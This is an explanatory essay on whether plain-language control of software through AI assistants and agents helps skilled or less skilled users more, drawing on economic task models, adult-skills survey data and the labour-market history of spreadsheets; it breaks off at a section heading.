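# Who gains when people can direct software in plain language: skilled or less skilled computer users?

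## What plain-language control changes, and which skills it may replace

A natural-language interface lets people control software by describing the result they want in ordinary words instead of using commands, formulas, menus or code. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, have brought such interfaces to spreadsheets, databases and programming tools that people used to spend months or years learning. Some researchers expect this to help most the people who never learned those tools, while others expect it to help most the people who already know what they are doing. They disagree partly because "skill" and "gain" can each mean several things.

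An office manager at a wholesaler might have two customer lists, one from the accounting package with invoices, due dates and payments, and the other with the sales team's contacts. The manager has to match the lists and flag every customer with an unpaid invoice, so that the right salesperson can ring them. But some names differ between the lists, such as "Harlow & Sons Ltd" and "Harlow and Sons", and two different customers are called J. Martin.

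### Three ways to do the job

In a spreadsheet, the manager tidies the names, writes a lookup formula that finds each invoice's customer in the contact list, and writes a second formula that compares the amount paid with the amount due. Excel's older lookup function, VLOOKUP, looks for an approximate match unless the user specifies an exact one, and on an unsorted list it can return the wrong customer without an error message. It also returns only the first match, so it matches every J. Martin invoice to the first J. Martin on the list. Writing such formulas is a form of end-user programming, or programming by people whose job is not programming.

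The manager could instead ask a programmer, which is already a way to control software in plain language, through another person. This is slow, because the request may wait in a queue for days. But a good programmer asks questions, such as whether a part-paid or disputed invoice counts as unpaid. The manager answers from knowledge of the business, and the programmer turns the answers into code.

The third route is an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps itself, such as opening files and running code, when a person asks. The manager attaches both files, types a sentence or two and gets back a marked list a few minutes later. An AI assistant only suggests text, answers or code, so the manager would get a lookup formula and still have to paste it into the right cell, copy it down the column and work out why forty rows show an error. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted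 Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes working with an agent as a move from doing the work to steering it by framing the problem, choosing what to hand over and verifying what comes back. The manager might also use vibe coding, which means having the agent build a small program that repeats the job every month and judging that program only by what it does, without editing the code.

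### Which skill goes away

The job draws on three skills. Operating skill is knowing how to make software do something, which includes syntax, formulas, menus and debugging. Domain knowledge is understanding the problem, in this case what counts as unpaid, which customers have sixty days to pay, and that Harlow's Leeds and Bradford branches settle their bills separately. Checking is judging whether the result is right and fit for use.

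The agent removes most of the need for operating skill but only some of the need for domain knowledge. A language model contains plenty of general information about invoices, and its code will probably allow for due dates without anyone mentioning them, but it has no access to an arrangement that the manager made over the phone and never wrote down. The manager has to realise that the arrangement matters and say so. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) treat the ability to phrase a good instruction as separate from domain knowledge, but they found no study in their review where better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage.

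People still have to check the results, and checking can get harder. A manager who receives a finished list hasn't seen the rows that failed to match, as she would have if she had written the formulas herself. Some checks need only arithmetic, such as whether the flagged amounts add up to the total outstanding in the accounting package, and an agent can run that check itself. Other checks need domain knowledge, as when the manager remembers that Martin paid last Tuesday and wonders why he is on the list. A few need the operating skill that the agent was supposed to make unnecessary, such as reading the code to find out how it treated names that nearly match.

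Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals, with varying experience of data science, the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, and the written brief warned participants of this. Given only the brief, the agent would construct a stand-in for "left the company" from some columns of the data and then predict it from those same columns, which produces a meaningless accuracy of about 90%. Of the 15 submitted notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw. The researchers chose the task because it brings out this failure, so the results don't give an error rate for office work in general. They do show that people can miss a serious flaw in work they asked an agent to do when the result is complete and fluent.

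### Replacing a skill and rewarding one

Skill replacement happens when a tool does what a skill used to do, so the skill matters less to output and people who have it may earn less. Skill complementarity happens when a tool makes a skill more productive, so people with that skill gain more. One tool can do both. The invoice agent replaces formula-writing, but it also makes knowledge of the accounts more productive, because someone with that knowledge can now act on it without first learning lookups.

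This makes "less skilled" ambiguous. An accountant with thirty years' experience may never have learned a lookup formula, while a new graduate may be quick with formulas but know little accounting. Plain-language control could help the accountant a great deal, even though the accountant is already an expert in the field, and the graduate would lose an advantage. Replacing operating skill therefore changes who is ahead if operating skill and domain knowledge tend to belong to different people, but it may do little to the ranking if the same people tend to have both.

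Levelling means that the gap in output between weaker and stronger workers shrinks. Skill replacement is only one possible cause. Crowston and Bolici interpret levelling as deskilling, arguing that workers no longer need as much skill to perform well. That seems too quick, since they leave open whether non-experts who use such a system learn to do the task without it. While people have the tool, their output would be levelled in the same way whether it taught them the skill or substituted for it, and only taking the tool away would show which it had done.

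Levelling also leaves out people who could not do the task at all. If the manager did not know how to write formulas and had no programmer to ask, nobody flagged the invoices. A new-task gain is the gain from doing a task one could not do before, rather than from doing a familiar task faster or better.

### What it means to gain

"Who gains" can refer to output, to time saved, to access to new tasks or to pay, and these can give different answers about the same two people. Suppose a novice needs 60 minutes to produce one matched list and an expert needs 15. With an agent, the novice needs 20 minutes and the expert seven and a half. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

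| | Novice | Expert | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per list, before | 60 | 15 | 4 | 45 |
| Minutes per list, after | 20 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| Lists per hour, before | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lists per hour, after | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 5 |

The ratio between novice and expert shrinks from 4 to about 2.7, whether measured in time or output. The difference in minutes also shrinks, but the expert, who used to produce three more lists an hour than the novice, now produces five more. The output ratio shrinks whenever the novice's percentage gain is larger than the expert's. The output difference shrinks only if the novice's percentage gain is more than 4 times the expert's, 4 being the original ratio. Here it is only twice as large (200% against 100%). A study that reports only percentage gains can therefore find levelling where the gap in finished work has widened. For a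 manager who could not do the job before, the percentage gain is undefined because the starting output is zero.

The link to pay is even less direct. Pass-through is the share of a gain on one task that reaches final output, employment or pay. Here it might be close to zero, because a wholesaler doesn't need eight matched customer lists an hour. The manager may do other work or go home on time, or the employer may keep the saving. The programmer who used to get the request may lose work, which a comparison of novice and expert managers would not show. Another manager, who earned a bit more for knowing Excel, may get more done but have less bargaining power. Economists track such effects through the skill premium, which is how much more educated or skilled workers earn than others. It can rise or fall whatever happens to speed.

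### Who the non-experts are

The best international evidence on adults' skills comes from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) interviews and tests people aged 16 to 65. The latest round, in 2022–23, covered 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies.

That round tested literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving". A sample task in the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* asks people to use an interactive map to find the fastest route that gets a child to school on time, includes the grocery shopping and ends at home by a set hour, then to change the plan when obstacles appear. People at Level 1 can solve simple problems with one explicit goal and a few steps. Those at Level 2 can manage several steps toward one goal, and those at Level 3 can handle several constraints or goals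 at once. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, across the OECD countries that took part, 7.7% of adults scored below Level 1, 21.5% at Level 1, 38.5% at Level 2, 27.3% at Level 3 and 5.0% at Level 4, the highest level. In total, 29% were at Level 1 or below. The invoice job has several conditions on what counts as unpaid, so it looks closer to Level 3 than to Level 2 even after an agent has taken over the formulas, though a manager who knows the accounts has an advantage that test-takers lack.

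These figures do not measure operating skill. The OECD dropped the survey's earlier test of problem solving on computers because it mixed up problem solving with computer skills, so people who could barely use a computer could not show how well they could solve problems. The OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills* warns that the two tests' results are not comparable, and that the new test did not systematically assess how well people handle technology. The most recent direct measurement of operating skill is the old test, which the OECD ran between 2011 and 2018.

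Its tasks are similar to the office manager's. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* lists them with difficulty scores. A person whose score equals a task's difficulty has a 67% chance of getting it right.

| Task | Difficulty | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one entry in a large spreadsheet by a single criterion and e-mail the answer | 268 | 1 |
| Find and mark the entries in a large spreadsheet that meet several criteria | 296 | 2 |
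| Move information from an e-mail into a spreadsheet and compute with unfamiliar built-in functions | 374 | 3 |

Someone who scored 290, the top of Level 1, had a 35% chance of completing a Level 2 task and a 13% chance of completing a Level 3 task. Doing the invoices by hand is probably closest to the last row.

In the OECD's *Adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills*, 29.7% of adults reached Level 2 or 3 on the computer test, and no more than about 5% reached Level 3. Another 43% scored at Level 1 or below. Most of the rest did not take the test: 11.7% had never used a computer, 10.0% chose paper, and between 5% and 7% failed a preliminary check of skills such as using a mouse or scrolling (the OECD's text and table give different figures).

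All of that evidence is at least eight years old, and people now use computers at work more than they did then. The OECD's *How has skills use changed over time* compares the two rounds and finds that computer use at work rose most in low- and medium-skilled occupations. On a five-point scale, it rose by 1.5 points among skilled agricultural workers and 0.7 among managers, and workers with little schooling closed part of the gap with everyone else. However, the scale measures only how often people use a computer, not how well. A warehouse worker can type into a stock system every day and never write a formula. Workplace studies also miss some of the least experienced people, because adults with no computer experience are less likely to be in the labour force, according to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*.

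### Two answers

One view is that the barrier was skill in operating software. Most adults lacked that skill, though many understood their own work well, so a tool that supplies it should help them more than it helps people who already had it. The opposing view is that an agent's output is only as good as the request and the checking, so people who know the domain, and perhaps the software too, will get more from each instruction, while others will get plausible work that they cannot judge. Crowston and Bolici call these outcomes a levelling effect and a multiplier effect. Ma and colleagues, who describe AI as a "leveler" or an "amplifier", cite published studies for each.

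Crowston and Bolici also guess at when each should occur. They expect levelling where the system's instructions are already written and people can easily judge the output, as with a button marked "flag unpaid invoices". They expect experts to pull ahead where people write their own instructions and have to assess and edit the output. The part about who writes the instructions fits poorly with the dozen or so studies they reviewed. In two of those, levelling appeared even though people could prompt fairly freely, and both of their examples of experience keeping its value had preset inputs. The part about judging output fits better. More experienced medical coders, for instance, gained more from an AI that suggested billing codes, because they were quicker to spot the wrong ones.

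## Economic theory: when an easier interface narrows or widens gaps

In economic theory, an easier interface can either narrow or widen the gap between skilled and less skilled users. The result depends mostly on what work is left for people once software handles the formulas, and on whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

Economists usually start from the task approach, which Autor, Levy and Murnane introduced in 2003 to explain how computers changed work, and which Acemoglu and Autor developed into a general model in 2011. In this approach a job consists of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Skill makes a person better at some tasks than at others, and in a competitive market each task goes to the person or machine that does it most cheaply. Computers took over routine tasks, such as recording transactions, which a programmer can write down as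 explicit rules. Workers in the middle of the pay scale did many of those tasks, which helps explain why the middle lost ground to both the top and the bottom.

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, separates two effects of machines taking over tasks. Workers lose those tasks, which lowers demand for their labour (the displacement effect). Production also gets cheaper, which raises demand for everything that goes into it, including the remaining labour (the productivity effect). Pay can therefore rise or fall overall. A natural-language interface likewise moves formula-writing from people to software, but it may also move the rest of the job from one person to another, as when an office manager makes customer lists instead of asking a programmer for them.

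Over the last forty years, occupations that lost the same kind of task to machines have not fared alike, contrary to what the basic version of the task approach predicts.

### Automating the easy part or the hard part

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) add two assumptions. The first is that people can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. The second is that jobs are bundles of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task in the bundle that a machine doesn't do. Bundles are hard to split because some knowledge is hard to pass on. For example, professionals can't fully delegate their expense claims because only they know why they incurred each expense.

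Under these assumptions, the hardest task that people still do determines who can enter the job. If software takes over the easier tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, get more done and earn more, but fewer people qualify. If software takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify and enter, and pay drops for those already in the job, even though everyone in it produces more. Autor has built on this second case to argue that AI could rebuild middle-class jobs.

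The same expert can first gain from automation and then lose. In the formal version of the model, automation takes over tasks in order, starting with those that need the least expertise. An expert's pay rises steadily as the machine does more of the supporting work, then drops at once to the wage anyone can earn when the machine can do the most expert task in the job. An Excel specialist might therefore gain from each improvement in formula suggestions until one makes the specialist unnecessary.

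To test this, Autor and Thompson compared US government descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, and recorded which tasks had been dropped or added. They scored the expertise of each task by how rare and field-specific its words are, so "elasticity" counts as expert and "profit" does not. Dispatchers lost expert tasks, such as rerouting telegraph circuits, while proofreaders lost inexpert ones, such as placing proof and copy side by side on a reading board. Where expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, pay grew by about 18% more. Where they rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, employment fell by about 5% relative to other occupations with a similar change in the number of tasks. Stock and inventory clerks, who lost expert tasks to computers, grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million between 1980 and 2018, while their average real hourly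 pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Accounting clerks, who lost mostly inexpert tasks, fell in number while their average pay rose.

The relationship is reliable, but changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that the other variables leave unexplained. The word score is also crude. Among managers, a higher score goes with lower pay, because official descriptions of executive work consist of vague phrases like "improve efficiency". Still, the pattern held when Autor and Thompson predicted the change in expertise using only each occupation's routine tasks in 1977, which makes it less likely that pay influenced the task descriptions.

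The theory's prediction for plain-language control depends on whether operating software is the hard part of a job or a supporting part. Writing a lookup formula supports an accountant's main work, but it may be the most expert task for someone whose job is producing reports that others request. The accountant's pay should then rise relative to the average and the report-writer's should fall, while more people become able to write reports. It would count against the theory if pay fell in jobs where software skill was only ever support and software had taken over no other tasks.

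An occupation's average can also hide differences among its workers. In the model of Freund and Mann (2025), workers in the same occupation differ in which of its tasks they do well, and automation changes how much each task counts. Two accountants with the same salary could fare differently if one is best at spreadsheets and the other at tax disputes.

### Three people and three skills

In a simple illustrative model with invented numbers, output on a job like the invoice list equals domain knowledge × operating skill × checking, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A natural-language interface raises everyone's operating skill to at least 0.8 and leaves the other two skills unchanged.

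| | Domain knowledge | Operating skill | Checking | Output before | Output with interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.648 |
| Complete novice | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Programmer new to the field | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.315 |

The domain expert's and the novice's scores both quadruple, because both people began with an operating skill of 0.2. The expert still scores nine times as high as the novice, but the difference between their scores grows from 0.144 to 0.576. If a customer list needs a score of 0.1 to be usable, the novice's list is still unusable. Even a perfect interface, which would raise operating skill to 1, would only bring the novice's score to 0.09.

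The programmer's output doesn't change. It was almost twice the expert's and is now less than half of it, and it was 17.5 times the novice's and is now about 4.4 times. Two studies of the same tool could therefore reach different but correct results. A study comparing novices with programmers would find a narrower gap, while a study comparing novices with domain experts would find an unchanged ratio and a wider difference in output.

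The interface might also help with checking, for example by running arithmetic tests itself. If it raised checking to at least 0.6, the novice would reach 0.144 and pass the threshold, while the expert, who already checks at least that well, would stay at 0.648. The ratio between them would halve to 4.5. The difference would be 0.504, a little less than with the plain interface but still far more than the difference of 0.144 without any tool.

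In this model, a person's percentage gain depends only on how much operating skill that person lacked. Among people with equally poor software skills, those who know less about the field should therefore not gain more in percentage terms. If they do, the model is wrong, most likely in its assumption that field knowledge and operating skill multiply.

If output is instead the average of the three skills, the expert's output rises from 0.67 to 0.87 and the novice's from 0.27 to 0.47. Both gain 0.2, so the difference between them stays the same, while the ratio of their outputs falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. A good formula can partly make up for a poor grasp of the accounts when skills are averaged, but hardly at all when they are multiplied.

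### Why one weak skill can spoil the rest

The case for multiplying skill across tasks comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer modelled production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can damage the whole product, and showed that output and wages then rise steeply with skill. Someone who scores 0.9 on each of three tasks produces 0.729, the product of the three scores, while someone who scores half as much on each produces an eighth of that.

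Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a limited amount of time, which the worker divides among the tasks that machines don't do. Suppose a manager has an hour to match customer names and judge disputed invoices, and the quality of each task equals its share of the hour. An even split produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software takes over the matching at a quality of 0.4, below the manager's 0.5, the manager can spend the full hour on the disputes, which produces 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The overall result improves, even though the matching is worse, because the manager can concentrate on the disputes.

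It follows that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because whatever the person still does now acts on a better product. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the popular indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up a job's tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other. (These indices measure less than their name suggests anyway. As Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, exposure means that AI can be involved in a task, and it doesn't tell how much of the job AI can take over.)

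When a task has weak links, the interface also raises the reward for the skills that people still have to supply. In the three-person example, an extra 0.1 of checking was worth 0.018 to the domain expert before the interface and 0.072 after it. This is skill complementarity. If the weak-link account is right, people who get the tool should shift time towards checking and decisions about the subject, and differences in those skills should explain more of the difference in their results than before. If domain knowledge predicts results less well with the tool than without it, the account is wrong for that task.

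But people do not automatically keep the tasks they do best. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. It can then be most efficient to leave a step in the chain to the AI even if a person would do it better. An office manager may be better than the agent at recognising that "Harlow & Sons Ltd" and "Harlow and Sons" are the same firm, but if the agent does everything before and after that step, having it stop and ask may not be worth the trouble. Existing patterns of use fit this model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Being better than the machine therefore protects a skill less in the middle of the work than at the start or end, where people decide what they want and whether they got it.

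### Saved effort and good ideas

The discussion so far treats the gain as better output, but some of it is saved effort, which benefits less skilled users more. In the earlier invoice example, the novice saved 40 minutes per list, while the expert saved seven and a half.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model this kind of gain in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In their model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the person may notice an improvement worth making and then has to make it. The work ends when the person notices nothing more to improve. Noticing improvements takes "opportunity judgment", and making them takes implementation skill, which for software is close to operating skill.

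In the version of the model used to study inequality, the tool adds θ/s to the value of each round, where θ is the quality of the tool and s is the person's implementation skill. Someone with half the skill therefore gets twice the boost. This is because the tool in this version only saves effort, without making improvements more likely to succeed, and less skilled people were spending more effort for the same result.

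An easier interface widens gaps that come from differences in judgment. A person who spots a further improvement half the time makes one improvement on average before stopping, while a person who spots one nine times out of ten makes nine. If the tool makes every round easier by the same amount, the second person gains nine times as much. For example, a manager might get a list of unpaid invoices, see that it would be more useful sorted by salesperson, then ask for the oldest debts first, and then wonder which customers have started paying later than they used to.

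If people differ a lot in implementation skill and less in judgment, the two forces produce a U-shape, in which the spread of output first narrows and then widens as the tool improves. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies finding AI to be a leveller may have captured the early stage, when the spread narrows, while computers reached the widening stage long ago. They also show that relative inequality can keep falling after absolute inequality has started to rise.

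Part of the U-shape looks like an artefact of the formula. If everyone has the same judgment, the spread widens again only after some less skilled workers have overtaken more skilled ones, because θ/s keeps growing fastest for those with the least skill. It is hard to see why they would overtake them. The believable part of the later widening comes from differences in judgment. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that the people who pull ahead as tools improve should be those with more ideas about what to ask for, whatever their previous skill with software.

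### When the AI does the whole task

Suppose instead that an AI agent can do the whole invoice job alone, to a standard of 0.4, and that people use its version whenever it beats their own. The novice and the programmer both get 0.4, while the domain expert, who does better by directing the software, stays at 0.648. The ratio of the expert's result to the novice's falls from nine to 1.6.

Skill now improves a person's result only if it takes them above the 0.4 that the agent delivers. A novice who doubled both domain knowledge and checking to 0.6 would reach only 0.288 with the interface, so the added skill would make no difference. This kind of levelling therefore weakens the reason to learn, at least for people who cannot expect to do better than the agent. If the agent improves to 0.7, all three people in the example get the same result.

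Equal output doesn't mean equal pay, though. If the agent reaches 0.4 without help, an employer has little reason to pay the novice for that output. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), wages depend heavily on whether the AI can work alone or only advise.

In their model, people's knowledge and the difficulty of problems are measured on the same scale from 0 to 1. A person solves a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but each question takes some of the helper's time. Firms therefore sort people into "workers", who take on problems as they come, and "solvers", who handle what the workers can't. More knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so one solver can support more of them. If a solver has time for two questions, and workers solve half their problems themselves,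 one solver supports four workers.

In the model, AI is a large supply of agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can work on problems by itself and can also advise. Non-autonomous AI, here called an AI assistant, can only advise. The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations for the two cases plotted in the paper, with knowledge spread evenly over the population and solvers who have time for two questions. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

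| Who, and how much the AI knows | No AI | AI only advises | AI also works alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least knowledgeable person, AI at 0.425 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Most knowledgeable person, AI at 0.425 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Least knowledgeable person, AI at 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person, AI at 0.85 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

In the model, AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most. They keep doing the work, and the advice is free because computing power is plentiful. The most knowledgeable people lose some of their value as advisers.

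AI that also works alone reverses this. The most knowledgeable people get a cheap staff of agents who bring them only the hard problems. With the weaker AI, the least knowledgeable people compete with agents for routine work and lose their best advisers, who now supervise agents instead. With the stronger AI, they end up better off than they started because they can ask an agent for help, but the most knowledgeable people gain far more. People whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always lose. Total output is higher when the AI can work alone, so a rule against autonomy would reduce both inequality and output.

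Ide and Talamàs use this to reconcile the evidence. They argue that the studies that found levelling gave people assistants, and that those results may not carry over to agents. It would count against the theory if agents with the knowledge of a typical junior worker raised the pay of the least knowledgeable workers. A defender could always reply that the agents knew more than that, so a fair test needs an independent measure of how the AI compares with the workers. The same agent may also count as weak in a country with a highly trained workforce and as strong in one without.

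In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people are certain to gain only if answering a question takes so little of a solver's time that each solver can support a large team, and if the AI knows less than the best people. When the AI matches the best people, the most knowledgeable lose. The model has full employment only if there are more problems to work on than people and agents can handle. Otherwise, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

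Another of the model's assumptions, that workers and agents know when they are stuck, matters more for spreadsheets and databases. It means that every failure reaches someone who might fix it. In Ma and colleagues' attrition exercise, by contrast, most of the submitted models still contained the flaw. When failures are invisible, low-cost agents are worth less to everyone, and least to people who can't tell a bad list from a good one. That tends to widen gaps even when the AI only advises, which is the opposite of what Ide and Talamàs predict.

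### Prices and demand

Theories about who becomes more productive don't predict how many people will have jobs, because productivity also changes prices, and prices change demand. Suppose an interface halves the labour needed to produce a custom report and competition halves the price. If customers then order 1.4 times as many reports, employment in report-writing falls by about 30%. If they order twice as many, it stays the same, and if they order four times as many, it doubles. In this example, employment falls if the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly orders respond to price, is below 1, and rises if it is above 1.

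Autor and Thompson assume that the price elasticity of demand is above 1 in every occupation. Their prediction that employment grows when software takes over expert tasks depends on this, because there must be enough extra work for the newcomers who can then enter. If customers want only a few more reports however cheap they get, newcomers and incumbents share a shrinking amount of work, and employment can fall along with pay. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for their work was saturated, rather than because fewer people qualified. Pay and job numbers alone can't separate the two explanations, but data on how much work customers bought, and at what price, would help.

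Strong demand can also reverse the theory's prediction for jobs in which software takes over only the easy tasks. In the model, a fixed number of people can do the hard tasks, so employment in those jobs cannot grow. Over ten or twenty years, however, more people can train for the hard tasks. If cheaper analysis makes many more firms want an analyst, the number of analysts may rise even as the entry requirements get stricter.

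Prices also affect individual gains. A novice who makes four times as many usable reports but sells them at a quarter of the old price earns the same as before. An experiment can't detect this effect if it gives a tool to a few hundred people while market prices stay the same. The office manager who uses the tool for the wholesaler's own accounts doesn't sell what she makes, so the lower price doesn't affect her. Her new lists increase the amount of programming done but not the number of programmers. Demand for software could therefore grow enormously while employment in programming shrinks, with much of the new work done by people counted in the statistics as managers, nurses or accountants.

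## Labour-market records of spreadsheets and office software

The electronic spreadsheet offers a historical test of these theories, because it let office workers do in seconds what had taken specialists a day. Economists have studied how spreadsheets and other office programs affected jobs and pay in the United States, Germany and Norway. Their records follow occupations and places over many years, which experiments can't do, but rarely show what any one person produced.

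### A day's work in seconds

Until the late 1970s a spreadsheet was a large sheet of ruled paper. Accountants wrote costs and revenues in the rows and months in the columns, then added both down and across to check the totals. Allen Sneider, then an accountant in Boston, told Goldstein in the radio report *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that one small change could take a day of erasing and re-adding. In a yearly budget with rows for wages, total costs and profit, each with twelve monthly figures and an annual total, a rise in the hourly wage changes all 39 figures. Every sheet that uses those figures has to change too.

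Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, had the idea for an electronic spreadsheet while watching a lecturer correct a grid of figures on a blackboard. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, he wrote the program with his friend Bob Frankston, and it went on sale as VisiCalc on 17 October 1979. A cell could hold a number or a formula that referred to other cells. When the user changed a number, the program recalculated everything that depended on it.

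Bricklin's teachers thought he was wasting his time, according to Pocket's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*. They asked why a manager would want to make a spreadsheet on a "toy" computer when the firm had secretaries, accountants and a data-processing department.

Lotus 1-2-3 arrived in 1983 and soon displaced VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Excel followed in 1985. Employers took longer to ask for the two newer programs. In the newspaper job advertisements collected for *New Technologies and the Labor Market* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2018), mentions of Lotus 1-2-3 first reached a third of their eventual peak in 1987, and mentions of Excel in 1993.

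Spreadsheets took over the arithmetic and the rewriting, but people still had to decide which costs belonged in the budget and whether the sales forecast was sensible. Spreadsheets also made a new kind of question easy to answer, such as what would happen to profit if the firm hired two more people or charged a little less. Sneider's clients began to ask many more such questions, and Goldstein attributes the growth in accounting jobs to this demand. People also still needed operating skill, but instead of adding long columns accurately, they had to write formulas, in which mistakes are common.

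### Counting clerks and accountants

According to popular accounts, spreadsheets destroyed clerks' jobs and created a larger number of better ones. The BBC, citing the Planet Money podcast, reports that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after VisiCalc. A Wall Street Journal column quoted by The Dangerous Economist (2026), a blog, also lists financial analysts among the occupations that gained.

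The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1999) gives counts of people by occupation for 1983 and 1998, from a monthly survey of households. The interval between them covers most of the spread of spreadsheets through offices. A 1990 study cited in *Considering Functional Spreadsheet Operator Usage Suggests the Value of Example Driven Modelling* (2008) dates the start of adoption to 1981 and found strong growth until its survey ended in 1987.

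| Occupation | 1983 (thousands) | 1998 (thousands) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970 | 1,726 | −12% |
| Secretaries | 3,891 | 2,914 | −25% |
| Data entry keyers | 311 | 711 | +129% |
| All administrative support | 16,395 | 18,410 | +12% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105 | 1,616 | +46% |
| Financial managers | 357 | 705 | +97% |
| Lawyers | 612 | 912 | +49% |
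| All managers and professionals | 23,592 | 38,937 | +65% |
| Everyone in work | 100,834 | 131,463 | +30% |

The survey found 244,000 fewer clerks and 511,000 more accountants, so the popular story has the direction right. The two years are not fully comparable, because occupation codes changed in the 1990s. But the claim that the number of accountants quadrupled is far off. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years before. Even the earlier peak of about 1.9 million was less than twice the number in 1983.

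The claim about financial analysts can't be checked with consistent data, because the household survey had no separate job title for them from 1983 to 1991. IPUMS's *Occupation Codes* shows that the finance titles in those years included financial managers, accountants, underwriters and "other financial officers". The number of financial managers, the nearest group with a count in both years, almost doubled.

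The most recent official figures, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), count jobs rather than people. They appear in its profiles *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, *Accountants and Auditors* and *Financial Analysts*.

| Occupation | Jobs | Ten-year projection | Median yearly pay | Usual entry requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 (2025) | −6% | $50,670 | Some college, no degree |
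| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 (2024) | +5% | $81,680 | Bachelor's degree |
| Financial analysts | 443,100 (2025) | +7% | $103,570 | Bachelor's degree |

Subtracting the 1983 count of people from these counts of jobs gives about 440,000 fewer clerks and 475,000 more accountants, close to the popular figures. But the two counts are not directly comparable, because a bookkeeper who works for two firms counts as two jobs but one person. The choice of measure matters a lot for clerks. FRED's *Employed full time*, which comes from the same household survey but excludes part-time and self-employed people, falls from 1,112,000 clerks in 2000 to 657,000 in 2019, then rises to 890,000 in 2025. New occupation codes in 2020 may explain part of that rebound, but the number kept growing afterwards.

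### What else changed

Between 1983 and 1998 the number of clerks fell by about 16,000 a year. BLS expects about 144,100 openings a year for clerks over the next decade, even though the occupation is shrinking, because people retire or move to other work. If turnover was similar in the earlier period, employers could have cut 16,000 posts a year by leaving some vacancies unfilled. The falling count therefore does not by itself establish the BBC's claim that these programs put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work.

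Comparison with other occupations weakens the case that spreadsheets increased the number of accountants more than the case that they reduced the number of bookkeeping clerks. The number of accountants grew faster than total employment but more slowly than the number of managers and professionals as a group. The number of lawyers grew slightly faster than the number of accountants, although spreadsheets did little for the core of a lawyer's work, so accounting may simply have grown along with other graduate professions. Employment in administrative support grew by 12% while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by 12%, so something reduced demand for bookkeeping clerks relative to the average office job. If the number of clerks had kept pace with total employment, there would have been about 840,000 more of them in 1998.

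Women also moved into the professions in these years. Their share of accountants rose from 38.7% in 1983 to 58.2% in 1998, an increase of about 513,000 women, while the number of men fell by about 2,000. Among lawyers, the share of women rose from 15.3% to 28.5%. Part of the growth in accounting may therefore reflect a larger supply of women with degrees, who might have entered the profession even without VisiCalc.

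Accounts departments also used many technologies besides spreadsheets. Evans's *Predicting AI job exposure* describes a century of accounting automation, from calculating machines and punch cards through mainframes and databases to cloud software. Payroll and invoicing packages, which post transactions automatically, probably replaced more of a bookkeeper's work than spreadsheets did. The number of data entry keyers more than doubled, which supports this because it fits with firms feeding records into large central systems.

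The growth in accountants did not last, either. The UCLA Anderson Review suggests that time-saving software may have contributed to the later shortage. Students were also turning away from the subject. According to Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, accounting majors fell from 22% of US undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%.

### Did computers raise their users' pay?

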